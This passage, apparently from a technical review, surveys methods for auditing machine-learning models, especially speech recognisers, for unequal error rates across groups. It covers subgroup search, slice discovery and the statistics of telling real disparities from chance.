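| 10% | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| 100% | 7.6 | 9.5 |

The gap was smallest when the added data contained no women. Men's error rate was slightly higher when men made up 90% of the added data than when it contained no men, which a shortage of men can't explain. The test included only 33 speakers, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. Whisper had already learned from a vast amount of speech by both genders, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a model first learns to recognise speech.

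Unequal degradation may depend mainly on how often a group appears in a particular condition. A training set could have equal numbers of men and women and plenty of noisy speech, all of it from men. Lin and colleagues cite evidence of a similar imbalance in broadcast recordings, where women more often appear in scripted settings and men in spontaneous conversation. A model trained on such data would have many examples of women's speech, but few of women speaking spontaneously. None of the three experiments above tested combinations of group and condition.

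### Errors that spread from another group's data

Errors in one group's training data can also harm other groups, because a single model learns from all the data. Suppose a simple model must give everyone the same answer, "yes" or "no", and half the training labels are "yes". Changing a few labels in one group could then reverse the answer for everyone.

Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, define a guarantee against this. They compare the model trained on the original data with the one trained on the corrupted data. With high probability, the change in a group's average prediction, multiplied by the group's share of the population, must be no more than:

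(net change in the group's "yes" labels + number of the group's records added or removed) / n + ε

Here n is the size of the original dataset and ε is a small allowance. Suppose a group makes up 10% of 10,000 records, and somebody changes 200 of its labels from "no" to "yes". The limit is 0.02 + ε, so the group's average prediction can move by up to ten times that, or 20 percentage points plus 10ε. If all the corruption is in other groups' data, the group's average can move by at most 10ε. With ε at 0.01, this is still 10 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak for small groups unless ε is very small.

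Hu and colleagues correct a model after training. A program searches for any listed group where the gap between the average prediction and the average label, multiplied by the group's share of the data, exceeds a threshold ε. It shifts that group's predictions and repeats the search until no such group remains. In one experiment, they predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, and changed some white men's labels from "no" to "yes". Ordinary models then became less accurate on average for white women, Black men and Black women, even though those groups' data was unchanged. The corrected models' average predictions stayed close to the right averages.

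The guarantee covers only yes-or-no labels, and only groups that the developer lists in advance. It applies to average predictions, so mistakes about individuals within a group can cancel out. It limits the effects of bad training data, but not of noise added when somebody uses the model.

### Experiments that separate the causes

Researchers can rarely separate these causes using everyday recordings, because groups differ in several ways at once. Lin and colleagues note that data from marginalised groups more often comes from echoing rooms and cheap microphones. A model may learn to treat the sound of the equipment as a sign of the speaker's group. Groups can also differ in vocabulary and speaking speed, which datasets rarely record. Lighting causes the same difficulty in photographs.

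Shamsaie and Modarressi's matched synthetic voices avoid these differences, and researchers could add the same noise to every recording. If a gap found in everyday recordings then disappeared, differences in words or equipment would be the likely cause. If it remained, the cause would have to be the voices themselves or the model's training.

To test whether the training data causes the unequal harm, researchers could train the same model twice, each time on 400 hours of speech, with half from men, half from women, and half in noise. The first version would train on 100 hours of each combination of gender and condition. The second would train on 200 hours of men in noise and 200 hours of women in quiet. If noise reduced accuracy more for women than for men only in the second version, the combinations in the training data would be the cause.

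If noise harmed women more in both versions, human transcripts of the noisy recordings could show whether noise hides more of what women say. Auditors would need to measure distance from the decision boundary separately, because another cause may act through it. For example, a model trained on too few noisy recordings of women could place its boundary too close to women's speech.

### Whether a more robust model is also fairer

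Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested this with models that predict from census records whether somebody earns more than $50,000. They used adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered to make it fail. The table shows how much more often each model predicted a high income for men than for women, averaged over three runs:

| Model and training | Original data | Data under attack |
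|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 19.0 points | 23.9 points |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Small neural network, ordinary | 18.6 points | 24.2 points |
| Small neural network, adversarial | 18.3 points | 18.9 points |

Adversarial training prevented nearly all the growth in the gap under attack but barely changed the gap in the original data. These gaps compare predictions, not error rates, so part of them may reflect real differences in income. By another measure, the training may have made logistic regression less fair. On the original data, the gap in the share of high earners the model correctly identified rose from 12.2 to 17.3 percentage points in men's favour.

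Rivas and Frank then limited the gap in predictions during adversarial training. At a moderate limit, the neural network's gap under attack fell to 9.6 points, and its average accuracy across the two answers fell by 3.1 points. But the network went from identifying high-earning men 9.9 points more often than high-earning women to identifying the women 9.8 points more often. An auditor who checked only the gap in predictions would have missed this reversal.

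Other attempts to improve robustness have also had uneven effects. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* notes that robustly trained image classifiers often remain more robust for some classes than others. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that removing noise from speech can distort some speakers' recordings more than others'. Training face recognisers on low-resolution images didn't reliably reduce disparity between groups.

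### Repair without group labels

Developers often don't know which groups a model serves badly, or have no record of who belongs to them. Guessing the groups is risky. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the same method for reducing bias could raise or lower accuracy for the worst-served group, depending on how the researchers divided the data.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, propose a method called MARLA that needs no group labels:

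1. The developer trains a model normally and runs it on examples held back from training.
2. A program gives more weight to examples for which the model assigned a low probability to the right answer.
3. It finds the few directions in the model's internal representation along which these examples vary most.
4. It learns a small correction to the model's output along those directions only.

Accuracy for the worst-served group rose on all seven datasets tested. It rose from 72.1% to 78.2% on hospital records and from 69.1% to 90.1% on photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds. On chest X-rays it rose from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%.

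Some rival methods did harm when they had no group labels. On records of heart patients, Just Train Twice reduced accuracy for the worst-served group from 93.3% to 67.2%.

*AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) clusters texts that have similar meanings and receive similar predictions, then uses a language model to write more examples of the labels that are scarce in each cluster. On five datasets, its results for the worst-served group were 0.3 to 1.5 points better than those of the best competing method.

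No method can guarantee success without assuming something about the groups, because a classifier's mistakes always form a group of their own, as *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) also notes. MARLA assumes that the important errors share a few directions in the model's representation. It can't recover information that the representation lacks, so it couldn't repair a gap caused by a codec removing the relevant sound.

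Neither MARLA nor AIA² has been shown to narrow a robustness disparity, because the experiments compared subgroups without adding perturbations. A developer could test this by measuring each group's error rate with and without noise, before and after the repair. The test would need group labels, even though the repair does not.

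## Searching for subgroups that nobody named in advance

An auditor who records ten yes-or-no attributes can divide people into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Many subgroups of interest leave some attributes open, such as women over 60 with any accent. Each attribute then has three settings (yes, no or either), which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 subgroups, counting the whole population as one. A computer can check them all, but 50 attributes would give about 7 × 10²³ subgroups, far too many to check. Checking one attribute at a time instead can miss even extreme differences in treatment, as the checkerboard example showed.

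Researchers have developed several ways to search for subgroups that a model serves badly. These methods differ mainly in whether they require labels for people's attributes and in how easy the resulting subgroups are to describe.

### Searching a defined class of rules

Kearns and colleagues limit the search to subgroups that a chosen class of rules can define. The class might contain every combination of recorded attributes, or every rule that tests whether a weighted sum of attributes exceeds a cut-off. The auditor needs each person's protected attributes (such as race and gender), the model's decision and, for error rates, the right answer. An outsider could audit a lender that uses secret consumer data, because the audit doesn't require the model's other inputs. The auditor either finds a subgroup that the model treats too differently or declares the model fair.

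The search scores each subgroup by the measure described earlier, its share of the population, α, times its gap from the overall rate, β. If the score may not exceed 0.01, the largest permitted gap depends heavily on the subgroup's size:

| Subgroup's share of the population | Largest permitted gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 2% | 50 points |
| 1% | 100 points |

A model that accepts half of all applicants could therefore reject every member of a 2% subgroup and still pass.

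In return, the audit needs relatively little data. Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of full combinations, but Kearns and colleagues note that the data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. That guarantee covers the product α × β, not the gap itself. If the product is accurate to within 0.005, the gap for a 2% subgroup could still be off by 25 percentage points.

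### Why no search is both fast and certain

Finding an unfairly treated subgroup amounts to predicting the model's decisions from protected attributes. Suppose a model accepts half of all applicants, and a subgroup that makes up a fifth of applicants has an acceptance rate of 80%. The rate for everyone else must then be 42.5%. Guessing "accepted" for members of the subgroup and "rejected" for the rest will be right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Conversely, if a rule based on protected attributes predicts the decisions better than a coin toss, the model must accept the people the rule picks out at a different rate from everyone else.

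Computer scientists call this kind of prediction problem weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means the learner doesn't assume any rule in the class is perfect. "Weak" means if some rule in the class beats a coin toss by a given margin, the learner only has to find one that beats it by a smaller margin. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing and weak agnostic learning are equivalent for models that accept half of all people. The same holds for false positive rates if the auditor looks only at people for whom the right answer is "no".

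Under standard assumptions, no fast method can solve weak agnostic learning on every dataset, even for rules as simple as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Because auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, it has the same limit. In practice, ordinary learning algorithms often succeed on real data, and Kearns and colleagues used linear regression for their searches. The auditor can directly measure the gap for any subgroup such a search finds, but a badly treated subgroup may still exist if the search finds nothing.

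### The game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also use the search to train a fairer model, which they describe as a game between two programs:

1. The Learner trains an accurate classifier.
2. The Auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, such as one with too many false positives.
3. The Learner trains another classifier, with a higher cost for false positives in the subgroups that the Auditor has named so far.
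4. The Auditor searches again, this time using the average behaviour of all the classifiers so far, and the two programs repeat the last two steps.

If the Learner fixes one subgroup's problem by shifting errors to another, the Auditor can identify the second subgroup in the next round. The final model picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision, so two identical applicants could get different answers.

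This version of the game eventually reaches the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but with no guaranteed limit on the number of rounds. A slower version has such a limit, provided that every search succeeds. Kearns and colleagues tested the faster version on data about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes. It roughly equalised false positive rates across the subgroups while still making useful predictions. However, each subgroup contained the cases where a weighted sum of the 18 attributes exceeded a cut-off, so the subgroups are hard to describe in words.

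### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

*Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) introduced DivExplorer, which finds subgroups whose descriptions anybody can read. It checks every combination of attribute values that covers at least a minimum number of recordings. The auditor supplies a table with one row per recording and one column per attribute, plus a column showing whether the model made an error. The auditor must first divide continuous attributes, such as speaking rate, into ranges such as low, medium and high.

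The auditor also sets a minimum support, the smallest share of the data that a subgroup may contain. The program then calculates each subgroup's divergence, which is its error rate minus the overall error rate.

Attributes can describe the recording as well as the speaker. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 recordings and counts how many transcripts are unusable (the numbers are invented):

| | Quiet | Noise |
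|---|---|---|
| Younger speaker, slow speech | 15 of 300 | 10 of 100 |
| Younger speaker, fast speech | 9 of 150 | 6 of 50 |
| Older speaker, slow speech | 10 of 200 | 8 of 80 |
| Older speaker, fast speech | 8 of 80 | 24 of 40 |

Overall, 90 transcripts are unusable, or 9%. With a minimum support of 3%, the search would produce these results, among others:

| Subgroup | Support | Unusable transcripts | Divergence |
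|---|---|---|---|
| Older speaker | 40% | 12.5% | 3.5 points |
| Fast speech | 32% | 14.7% | 5.7 points |
| Noise | 27% | 17.8% | 8.8 points |
| Older speaker, fast speech | 12% | 26.7% | 17.7 points |
| Older speaker, noise | 12% | 26.7% | 17.7 points |
| Fast speech, noise | 9% | 33.3% | 24.3 points |
| Older speaker, fast speech, noise | 4% | 60.0% | 51.0 points |

An auditor who compared only older and younger speakers would see a modest gap and miss that the recogniser fails for most older people who speak fast in noise. With a minimum support of 5%, the search would miss this too. It would report fast speech in noise as the worst subgroup, which combines older speakers, whose failure rate is 60%, with younger speakers, whose failure rate is 12%.

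The minimum support also speeds up the search. Adding an attribute never makes a subgroup larger, so once a subgroup is too small, the program can skip every narrower version of it. In *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021) report that the program can process 100,000 subgroups in about a dozen seconds.

The same shortcut doesn't work for error rates, because adding an attribute can raise or lower them. An older program, Slice Finder, stops searching when it reaches a subgroup with a large and statistically significant gap. Pastor and colleagues point out that it can therefore miss important subgroups. In the example, a search that stopped at "noise" would never reach the older, fast speakers in that subgroup.

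### How much each attribute contributes

DivExplorer works out which attributes matter most using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's score between its members. The program adds a subgroup's attributes one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much the divergence changes when it adds each one. In the example, noise contributes 19.5 of the 51 points, fast speech 18.0 and age 13.5. These figures describe the pattern in the data and don't prove that age or speed causes the failures.

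Pastor and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among people who didn't reoffend, the score wrongly marked 9% as high risk overall, but 68% of men under 25 with more than three previous offences. Youth and previous offences contributed about equally to this gap, and being male contributed little. The search only considered subgroups of at least about 100 people, but a false positive rate counts only those who didn't reoffend, so the 68% is based on only part of the subgroup.

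DivExplorer can analyse any number attached to a recording, so it can also search directly for robustness disparities. An auditor with a quiet and a noisy version of each recording could enter the rise in word error rate (WER) between the two, instead of the WER itself, and the search would find the subgroups whose transcripts degrade most in noise.

### What the search found in speech models

*Exploring Subgroup Performance In End-to-End Speech Models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2023) applied DivExplorer to models that understand spoken commands. Its authors include all three of DivExplorer's inventors. The larger version of wav2vec 2.0 understood 93.2% of commands overall, but only 74.8% in the worst subgroup. These were commands by men aged 22 to 40 who spoke fast, with long silences, and didn't name a room.

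Replacing the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 with the larger one raised overall accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2%, but lowered it in 32% of the subgroups. For men who gave "activate" commands slowly, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 75.8%. Replacing the smaller wav2vec 2.0 with HuBERT raised accuracy in 97% of the subgroups. The subgroups overlap, so the 32% and 97% figures don't show how many people each change helped or harmed.

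All 3,793 recordings came from ten speakers. The minimum support of 3% guaranteed more than 100 recordings per subgroup, but those recordings could have come from only two or three speakers. An auditor can avoid this problem by also setting a minimum number of speakers per subgroup.

A later study, *Towards Comprehensive Subgroup Performance Analysis in Speech Models* by Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, examined transcripts of audiobooks. The smaller wav2vec 2.0 model had a word error rate of 6.1% overall but 17.0% for women's short, fast utterances. The larger version had a rate of 11.3% for the same subgroup. Speaking rate and length came from the recordings and transcripts, so auditors can often add such attributes without asking speakers for anything more.

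Koudounas and Giobergia (2024), in *Houston we have a Divergence*, ran Whisper on radio communications from NASA's Apollo missions and searched for subgroups defined by attributes including speaker, noise level, speaking rate and pauses. The medium-sized English version got 80% of words wrong overall. It did worst, at 83%, on fast speech with relatively little noise, and best, at 77%, on fast speech by one of the mission's communicators in recordings with a less noise-like sound. The gap between these subgroups was only 6 points, but the model performed very poorly on all of them.

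After further training on the Apollo recordings, the model's overall WER fell to 60%, and every subgroup was within 1 point of that. Accuracy improved as the gaps narrowed, so the model did not reach parity by becoming less accurate. In the largest version of Whisper, the same kind of training reduced overall WER from 75% to 50% but barely narrowed the gaps.

### When attributes are missing, too detailed or too numerous

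A search over recorded attributes can't find a subgroup that depends on something nobody recorded. A language model can add the missing labels. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which sorts texts by any criterion the user describes. In the paper's example, a developer suspects that a filter for toxic comments makes more mistakes on comments related to Muslims. A keyword search for "Muslim" or "Islam" would miss comments that refer to Muslims indirectly.

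The labels can be debatable. For example, SemSlicer selected a comment that criticises Turkey's government without mentioning religion. If the labelling model and the filter make the same kind of mistake, an audit based on these labels could exaggerate or hide a gap.

Recording more detail can also make a search worse. Herron and colleagues warn that splitting speakers by attributes unlikely to affect recognition, such as narrow bands of middle age, leaves fewer speakers in each subgroup. They suggest combining very small groups into an "other" category, but acknowledge that this erases differences between the people in it. The combined category can also hide a gap if the recogniser works well for some of its groups and badly for others.

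With hundreds of attributes, even fast searches slow down, and the results fill up with near-duplicates. For example, in the COMPAS data, the two subgroups with the highest false positive rates were young men with more than three previous offences and young people with more than three previous offences. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) designed *Divisi* to help with both problems. It searches approximately instead of exhaustively, lets the user re-rank the results and shows how much subgroups overlap. The 13 data scientists who tried it particularly valued finding attributes they hadn't expected to matter.

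Companies often can't collect demographic information from users after releasing a product. In *Leveraging confidence models for identifying challenging data subgroups in speech models*, Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024) use recorded attributes to find the difficult subgroups, then train a second model to recognise their likely members without those attributes. Companies can use this method to keep monitoring known subgroups, but not to discover one that the original attributes couldn't describe.

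### Clustering without labels

Slice discovery needs no recorded attributes at all. It usually works as follows:

1. A program converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs.
2. It groups inputs with similar embeddings, often taking the model's predictions or errors into account as well.
3. It ranks the groups, called slices, by how badly the model does on them.
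4. A person examines the worst slices and tries to describe what their members have in common.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used such a method to find 15 subgroups of chest X-rays, with between 223 and 4,354 images each. The researchers compared the subgroups with the hospital's records. How the image was taken, such as from the front or the side, explained the subgroups better than the patient's sex or ethnicity did. One of the worst-served subgroups contained many images with pacemakers. The researchers could see this only because somebody had labelled pacemakers in 200 of the 22,281 test images.

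Other subgroups remained unexplained. Two had similar records, but the model was 91% accurate on one and 85% accurate on the other. Some of the most extreme results arose partly because the program clustered images by the model's predictions as well as their appearance. This helps explain the earlier subgroup in which the model labelled almost everybody as ill.

### Amazon's speaker cohorts

*Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022), by Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon, compared clustering speakers by voice with grouping them by where they lived, using recordings from a commercial voice assistant. For the geographic search, the researchers looked for US ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category, then chose the category for which the recogniser was least confident. For clustering, they made an embedding of each speaker's voice from the assistant's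 wake word, sorted the voices into 50 clusters and selected the 10% of clusters with the lowest confidence.

| Method | Share of the data in the worst-served cohort | WER compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP codes | 0.8% | 41.7% higher |
| Voice clusters | 10% | 65.0% higher |

Clustering found a larger gap in a much larger group than grouping by ZIP code did, although the two methods used different datasets. ZIP codes are also a crude guide to how people speak. When Dheram and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two ZIP-code cohorts apart by sound, it correctly classified only 40% of the training recordings from the worst-served areas.

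However, the researchers didn't analyse what the speakers in the low-scoring voice clusters had in common. They saw it as a strength that the method needs no demographic labels, and a developer can collect more recordings of similar voices without knowing who is speaking. But the result can't show whether the recogniser disadvantages people of a particular age, accent or ethnicity. The method would also miss a group whose words the recogniser gets wrong with high confidence.

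Human transcribers also had more trouble with the low-scoring voices. Two randomly chosen transcribers disagreed on 26.7% of these recordings, compared with 20.0% of the others, so some of the measured gap may come from mistakes in the human transcripts.

### Clustering by audible features

Clusters are easier to interpret if they are based on features that people can hear. For a bachelor's thesis, *Discovering Bias in Dutch Automatic Speech Recognition*, Jones (2024) measured 17 features of about 300 speakers' voices, including pitch, the length of certain vowels and articulation rate (speech sounds per second, excluding pauses). The speakers were Dutch children, teenagers and older adults, as well as teenagers and adults who had learned Dutch as a foreign language.

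Jones sorted the speakers into five clusters using different sets of features, then calculated how far each cluster's WER was above that of the best-served cluster. The table shows the average gap in percentage points across five recognisers:

| How the speakers were grouped | Reading aloud | Talking to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded age and language background | 24.1 | 16.0 |
| Articulation rate only | 23.3 | 8.4 |
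| All 17 features | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| Pitch only | 4.0 | 4.2 |

When people read aloud, clustering by articulation rate alone revealed almost as large a gap as the recorded groups did. Clustering by all 17 features halved the measured gap, probably because less relevant features influenced the clusters. When people talked to a machine, no set of features revealed a gap close to that between the recorded groups. An auditor who had clustered only by pitch would have concluded that the recognisers performed fairly evenly across speakers. A small gap between clusters may therefore mean only that the auditor chose the wrong features.

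### What people infer from a slice

Clustering is useful only if somebody can work out what a slice represents. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. Each slice contained photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. For each slice they were shown, the students saw 20 images and described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on. For one slice, all three students who saw it suggested broccoli on pizza.

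Of the 60 slices, 20 came from the slice-discovery program Domino, 20 came from another called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random selections of the model's errors. The researchers collected a new sample of photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

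| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Images that matched the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Overall, 51% of the descriptions were correct. Students found the slices from both programs easier to describe than random errors, but only Domino's slices led to significantly more correct descriptions. Descriptions that fitted more images were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two programs.

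Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs pick out a group's errors and leave out its successes. Suppose a model detects 90 of 100 stop signs in snow. A program that collects only the ten failures produces a slice that makes snowy stop signs look like a weakness, although the model works well in snow.

The students also interpreted the same slices differently. Three students saw each slice from the two programs. They all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices, and all three disagreed with one another on 30%. The study was small and used everyday objects, which people recognise easily. Describing what a set of voices or X-rays has in common is probably harder.

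### Newer methods for slice discovery

In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) search for slices that have many errors and whose members closely resemble one another. Their program links each input to its nearest neighbours and favours slices with many links between members. In a benchmark with known problem slices, 47% to 61% of the ten examples the program ranked highest belonged to the right slice, depending on the type of problem. For Domino, the range was 36% to 53%. The benchmark doesn't test whether people draw the right conclusions from the slices, and the student experiment suggests that greater similarity alone won't ensure that they do.

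In another approach, a person helps with the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 wrongly answering that Montreal is further north than London. The program might suggest a second error, in which the model answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. The person confirms that both errors fit the same pattern, perhaps a tendency to treat colder places as more northern, and the program uses that answer to choose the next error to suggest.

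In experiments, the program learned to identify categories of online comments from the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B. It mostly requested labels for the comments whose classification was least certain. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", it reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. It needed only a few hundred labels to learn to identify comments about women or Christians, but it hardly improved on some categories based on readers' reactions, even with up to 1,000 labels.

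The categories already existed in the dataset, so the experiment tested how few resources a program needs to learn to recognise a known slice. It didn't test whether the program could discover a new slice, or whether a language model made more errors on a slice's comments. Accuracy can also make the results look better than they are. If a fifth of comments belong to a slice, a program that never assigns any comment to it is 80% accurate.

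### Choosing and combining searches

The choice of search depends mostly on which labels the auditor has:

| Search | Labels needed | How readable the subgroups are | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined class of rules | Protected attributes and, for error rates, right answers | Clear for combinations of attributes, poor for weighted sums | Large gaps in small subgroups, and any subgroup that the learning algorithm fails to find |
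| Recorded attributes, as in DivExplorer | Every attribute of interest and right answers | Clear, because each subgroup is a short list of attributes | Subgroups below the minimum support, and traits that nobody recorded |
| Clustering | Right answers or the model's confidence, but no attributes | Often unclear, and people may misinterpret them | People whom the embedding doesn't place together |

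An auditor can also use clustering to find attributes for a search with more readable results. Suppose people listen to the cluster of voices that the recogniser handles worst and notice that many are hoarse. The auditor could label hoarseness across the whole test set and run DivExplorer with it alongside age and background noise. That search would include hoarse speakers whom the recogniser understands well, so it would show whether the recogniser does worse on hoarse voices in general or the clustering had only grouped its failures together. The auditor would still need new recordings to confirm the result, because the same data would have both suggested the idea and tested it.

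## Telling a real disparity from chance and from the auditor's choices

A subgroup's measured error rate depends partly on which people happened to be in the test set and partly on the auditor's decisions, such as whether to delete "um" from transcripts before scoring them. Statistics can estimate the effect of chance, but an auditor has to repeat the analysis with different decisions to see how much they affect the result.

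### Small samples

Suppose a recogniser produces unusable transcripts for 5 of the 50 speakers in a subgroup, a failure rate of 10%. The 95% confidence interval, a range that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples, runs from about 4% to 21%. The true rate could therefore be less than half the measured rate or more than double it. If the recogniser failed for 50 of 500 speakers, the interval would be about 8% to 13%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many people.

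Adding more recordings of the same people helps much less. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) explains that errors in one speaker's recordings are not independent, because the recordings share features of that speaker. If each speaker contributes m recordings and the results of any two have a correlation of ρ, then n recordings are worth only about this many independent ones:

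n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 recordings from ten speakers and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1,000/10.9, or about 92.

The 2021 paper's remedy is a regression in which each speaker has an individual effect:

log(expected errors per word) = effect of the group + effect of the speaker

The more speakers within a group differ from one another, the larger a gap between groups must be for the regression to attribute it to the group. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), which introduced the Fair-Speech dataset, used this method and found that only some gaps between groups were statistically significant, including those between Black speakers and every other ethnic group. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) also adjusts for what people said. It models inserted words separately from other errors, which is useful when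 most insertions come from a few transcripts in which the model repeats itself in a loop.

### Comparing two degradations

A robustness disparity is harder to measure than an ordinary disparity because it combines four error rates instead of two, and each rate has its own sampling error. Suppose each rate comes from a separate set of n recordings, and the result for a single recording has variance v:

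variance of the gap between two error rates = 2v/n

variance of the gap between two degradations = 4v/n

To measure the second gap as precisely as the first, the auditor needs four sets of recordings instead of two, with about twice as many recordings in each.

Adding noise to the same recordings reduces the problem. A speaker who is hard to transcribe in quiet is usually hard to transcribe in noise too, and subtracting one result from the other removes much of that shared difficulty. If ρ is now the correlation between a recording's results in quiet and in noise, the variance falls to 4v(1 − ρ)/n. The table gives the 95% margin of error for 200 independent recordings per set and failure rates of about 20%:

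| What the auditor compares | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Two error rates | ±7.8 points |
| Two degradations, separate recordings | ±11.1 points |
| Two degradations, same recordings, ρ = 0.5 | ±7.8 points |
| Two degradations, same recordings, ρ = 0.8 | ±5.0 points |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two language models, subtracting their scores question by question. The gain in precision depends on analyzing the results as pairs, so an auditor who perturbs the same recordings but treats the two sets as unrelated will overstate the uncertainty.

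Understating uncertainty may be more common than overstating it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time does so only about 67% of the time.

### Many comparisons

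An auditor who tests 20 subgroups under 12 perturbations makes 240 comparisons. A gap is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. So even if the model has no disparity, about 12 of the 240 comparisons will look significant, and an auditor who published only those would make a fair model look unfair.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each gap must reach a level of about 0.02%. This keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%, but it misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

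p-value ≤ q × rank / number of tests

It then flags that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value. With q at 10% and 240 tests, it would flag the ten gaps with the smallest p-values if the tenth-smallest were 0.0042 or less. Under suitable conditions, no more than 10% of the flags will be false on average.

### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate a lower bound on every subgroup's disparity, such that all the bounds are correct together with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They use the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one:

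1. The auditor measures each subgroup's disparity, here its average error minus the overall average.
2. A program draws a new dataset of the same size at random from the original. Some people appear several times and others not at all. The program then measures every disparity again.
3. For each subgroup, it subtracts the original disparity from the new one. It multiplies the result by the subgroup's share of the original data and by its share of the new data, then keeps only the largest result across all subgroups.
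4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 hundreds of times and finds the value t that 95% of these largest results do not exceed.
5. Each subgroup's lower bound is its measured disparity minus t/p², where p is its share of the original data.

The bounds stay valid even when the auditor searches them for the worst case, because t allows for the largest chance deviation among all the subgroups. The multiplication in step 3 stops tiny subgroups from dominating, since replacing one person in a subgroup of three can change its error rate by 33 percentage points.

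But dividing by p² in step 5 makes the bounds for small subgroups almost useless. The correction for a subgroup with 5% of the data is 100 times that for one with 50%, although its ordinary sampling error is only about three times as large. Cherian and Candès therefore divide each result in step 3 by a number proportional to p^1.5 and multiply the correction in step 5 by the same number. The correction then grows in proportion to 1/√p, as ordinary sampling error does. To keep the calculation stable, they hold the divisor constant for subgroups below a chosen size (1% of the data in their experiments), so the bounds for those subgroups again widen quickly as p shrinks.

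In one simulation with 1,600 cases, rescaling raised the share of acceptable subgroups that the bounds could show to be acceptable from 38% to 74%. It also slightly loosens the bounds for the largest subgroups. The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. Rescaled bounds meant to all hold at once 90% of the time did so in 81% of trials with 200 cases and 88% with 1,600. The method assumes independent cases, so an auditor of speech recognisers should draw whole speakers in step 2 instead of single recordings.

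Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging possible problems because they consider a false flag less serious than a false assurance. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, to find subgroups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25.

### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

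A search for the worst subgroup tends to select subgroups that had bad luck in the sample as well as those the model serves badly. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% in each of 100 separate subgroups of 50 people. The subgroup with the worst observed result will typically have about 11 failures, a rate of 22%. If the auditor then tested 50 new people from that subgroup, the expected failure rate would be 10%.

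The simplest correction is to search one part of the data and measure the result on another. Here too, all of a speaker's recordings should go into the same part. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine this with a comparison against artificial subgroups called decoys. Their procedure, JANUS, looks for properties of questions that go with more or fewer errors by a language model:

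1. The auditor lists yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", before looking at any errors, and divides the questions into a discovery set and a held-out set.
2. For each property, a program subtracts the error rate on discovery questions without it from the rate on those with it.
3. The program makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy has the same number of questions as the real property, but any gap it shows is due to chance.
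4. It chooses the lowest cut-off at which chance would account for an estimated 10% or less of the properties selected. For example, if 2 of 200 decoys exceed a cut-off, chance should produce about 0.4 selections among 40 real properties. If five real properties exceed it, the estimate is 0.4/5, or 8%.
5. The auditor reports a selected property only if its gap on the held-out questions has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

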